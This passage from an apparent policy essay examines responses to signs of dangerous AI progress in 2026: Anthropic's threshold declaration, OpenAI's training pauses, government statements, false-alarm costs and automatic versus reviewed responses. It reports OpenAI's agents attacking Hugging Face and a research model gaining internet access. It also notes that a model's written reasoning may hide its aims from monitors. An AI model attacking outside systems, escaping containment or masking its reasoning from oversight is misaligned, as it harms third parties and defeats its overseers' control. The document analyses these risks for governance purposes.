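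METR's report gave the declaration some independent support. But Anthropic's policy requires a comparison with the fastest sustained progress, and METR's baseline may have been an unusually slow period. Observation alone might therefore not have shown whether the declaration was justified.

Meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to much less than it recommends for the industry as a whole:

| Concern | What Anthropic plans to do | What it recommends for all leading developers |
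|---|---|---|
| Theft and misuse | Carry out ambitious security research, and become better than outside testers at finding ways around its safeguards | Make a strong case that even state-backed groups could not use or steal the models to cause a catastrophe |
| Insiders | Log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for threats | Prevent even the chief executive from misusing the models |
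| Dangerous AI behaviour | Test its models' tendencies systematically | Make a strong case that the models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own |

The company also promises to publish its findings and have at least one outside expert review them. None of these plans requires it to slow down. It says it cannot commit to the industry-wide recommendations on its own, though it has made some promises that apply if it is confident that its competitors are doing the same.

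The modest consequences may have made the declaration easier. If meeting the threshold had meant stopping all training, Anthropic would have had a strong reason to wait for undeniable evidence. A company that measures whether AI has reached a threshold has an incentive to find that it hasn't if reaching it would require a burdensome response. This is a good reason to have someone outside the company do the measuring.

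### OpenAI's two pauses

*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced in August 2026 that OpenAI had temporarily slowed its development of larger models, including by pausing some reinforcement learning for two weeks. The main reasons it gave were that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and that early evidence suggested its upcoming model Astra might reach the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in its safety framework. Rapid progress in OpenAI's internal research made the matter more urgent.

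The two-week pause ended, but Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reported that many computing jobs would stay paused until OpenAI had moved them to more secure systems, and that safety research would move first.

OpenAI also introduced an automatic response, described in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Monitoring software should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. If staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they must pause the training run or test. The rule can work only if the software notices the problem. Fortune points out that a model's written reasoning, one possible source of evidence, does not always reflect its real aims.

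The second pause began on 20 September, when OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models until 1 October because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the current safeguards. OpenAI trains its most advanced models without live internet access, and its strongest models continually look for weaknesses in the containment. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Staff must also make an evidence-based argument that a model is safe, and the model must pass a review before it moves from research to use by staff, and again before release.

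These pauses show that a leading company can stop expensive work even when no law forces it to. But both were mainly responses to security problems that engineers could try to fix, so it was fairly clear when work could resume. A company that paused because its rate of progress had doubled would have no such problem to fix. It would have to decide what should be different before it started again, and its rivals might keep going in the meantime.

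The August pause is nevertheless some evidence for thresholds. OpenAI acted on early signs that Astra might reach the critical level, without waiting for confirmation. The threshold gave staff an agreed name for the problem, though the company still chose its own response.

### What governments did in November

Governments and international bodies responded mainly with statements:

| Date | Step | What it obliges anyone to do |
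|---|---|---|
| 9 November | Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | It promises outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, without deadlines or common limits on risk |
| 23 November | UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight | Nothing yet |
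| 30 November | UK Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI | Nothing yet, though Burnham will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI |

The signatories of the Paris Call included France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The signing came four days after METR's report on Anthropic, so the text was probably not a response to that report.

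Guterres's proposal, reported in Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026), would produce a framework around November 2027. If a 12-month window had opened when METR published its findings, it would have closed by then.

Burnham, Britain's prime minister, came closest to describing crunch time. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), a statement from his office, reports his warning that AI might soon reach a tipping point and begin to improve itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. A parliamentary committee had called in September for a British AI law. But Burnham indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's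 *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

None of these steps would stop or slow a training run. They may still be useful, because officials who have already agreed on principles and set up a committee can act faster later. In June, the US Commerce Department used existing export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models. Governments can act quickly if they already have the legal power, so the most valuable preparation may be to pass laws that give officials limited powers and specify when they may use them.

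### The price of a false alarm

False alarms make people less likely to respond to the next one. Grace recalls leaving an Oxford dormitory for so many alarms in quick succession that by the last one she hardly worried about fire. The effect on a warning system can be large. The indicator in the earlier example had a 10% false-alarm rate and an 80% hit rate. Suppose officials act on an alarm with 80% probability if they have never seen a false one, and 40% if they have.

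If the window opens in the sixth year, there is a 41% chance of at least one earlier false alarm. The possibility of false alarms lowers the chance that the indicator detects the window and officials act from 64% to 51%. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why people who sound an alarm should state how likely it is to be wrong. If they said the alarm was 30% likely to be right, their reputation suffers less when nothing happens.

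Acting too early could also waste money. In his interview with Cotra, Wiblin imagined running Open Philanthropy when the first signs of an intelligence explosion appeared. He thought he might hesitate for a long time, afraid of spending $10 billion too early and having nothing to show for it. Cotra found this very plausible.

His fear is reasonable even if spending the money is the right decision. By the cost-loss rule, an alarm that is 30% likely to be real justifies spending $10 billion if that would prevent more than about $33 billion of harm. But there is a 70% chance that the alarm is false and the funder looks foolish. An organisation that judges its staff by results alone will discourage them from taking such bets.

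Cotra added that a funder might not feel that the moment had come. AI could be excellent at mathematics and some kinds of safety research while still making bad mistakes in the funder's own work. The funder's staff would then not see in their daily work how capable AI had become.

Spending in stages reduces the waste. Suppose the funder spends $500 million after the first alarm and the other $9.5 billion only if a second, independent indicator also raises an alarm. With the same error rates as before, and a 5% prior chance that a window opens that year, the funder's expected waste after a first alarm falls from about $7 billion to $1 billion. But the second indicator would miss one real window in five, and the funder would then hold back most of the money when it was needed.

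A funder can also choose preparations that keep their value after a false alarm. Cotra suggests that a funder could own chips, rent them out in normal times, and use them for protective research during crunch time. The funder would still need permission to run the best models on them. If the alarm proved false, it could go back to renting the chips out.

### Automatic responses or reviews?

Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule, work stops automatically unless someone can show that the alert is false. Most organisations carry on when they are in doubt. OpenAI's rule is practical because one company controls the training run and can restart it after a mistake.

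An automatic slowdown of the whole industry would be much riskier, because a wrong measurement would be costly and companies would have a strong incentive to manipulate whatever number triggered it. Sarma and colleagues are right that people need to consider the circumstances before a slowdown like this. But a trigger that only requires a review can also fail, since the reviewers may keep asking for more evidence until it is too late to act.

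Setting a deadline and deciding in advance what happens if the reviewers cannot agree would combine the two approaches. The right default depends on the cost of a mistake:

| Response | Cost if the alarm is false | Reasonable rule |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing one training run | Some lost time and computing power | Pause automatically until staff have explained the alert |
| Admitting outside evaluators | Staff time and some loss of secrecy | Admit them automatically |
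| Spending an emergency fund | The money already spent | Make a small first payment automatically, then review |
| Slowing the whole industry | Possibly very large | Hold a review with a deadline, followed by a short, limited slowdown if the reviewers cannot rule out the danger |

A 30-day review would take about a twelfth of a 12-month window. That delay is acceptable if the reviewers already have access to the evidence, but not if they must first spend months negotiating for it.

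Someone also has to enforce the default. A company that can rewrite its own rule can do so just before the rule becomes inconvenient, and Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between late February and early July 2026. A contract between companies would be harder to change, but Cotra expects that an agreement to devote, say, half of their computing power to safety would raise serious antitrust problems. A law could avoid those problems, but it would need regulators technical enough to judge what counts as safety work, and she thinks governments do not have them yet.
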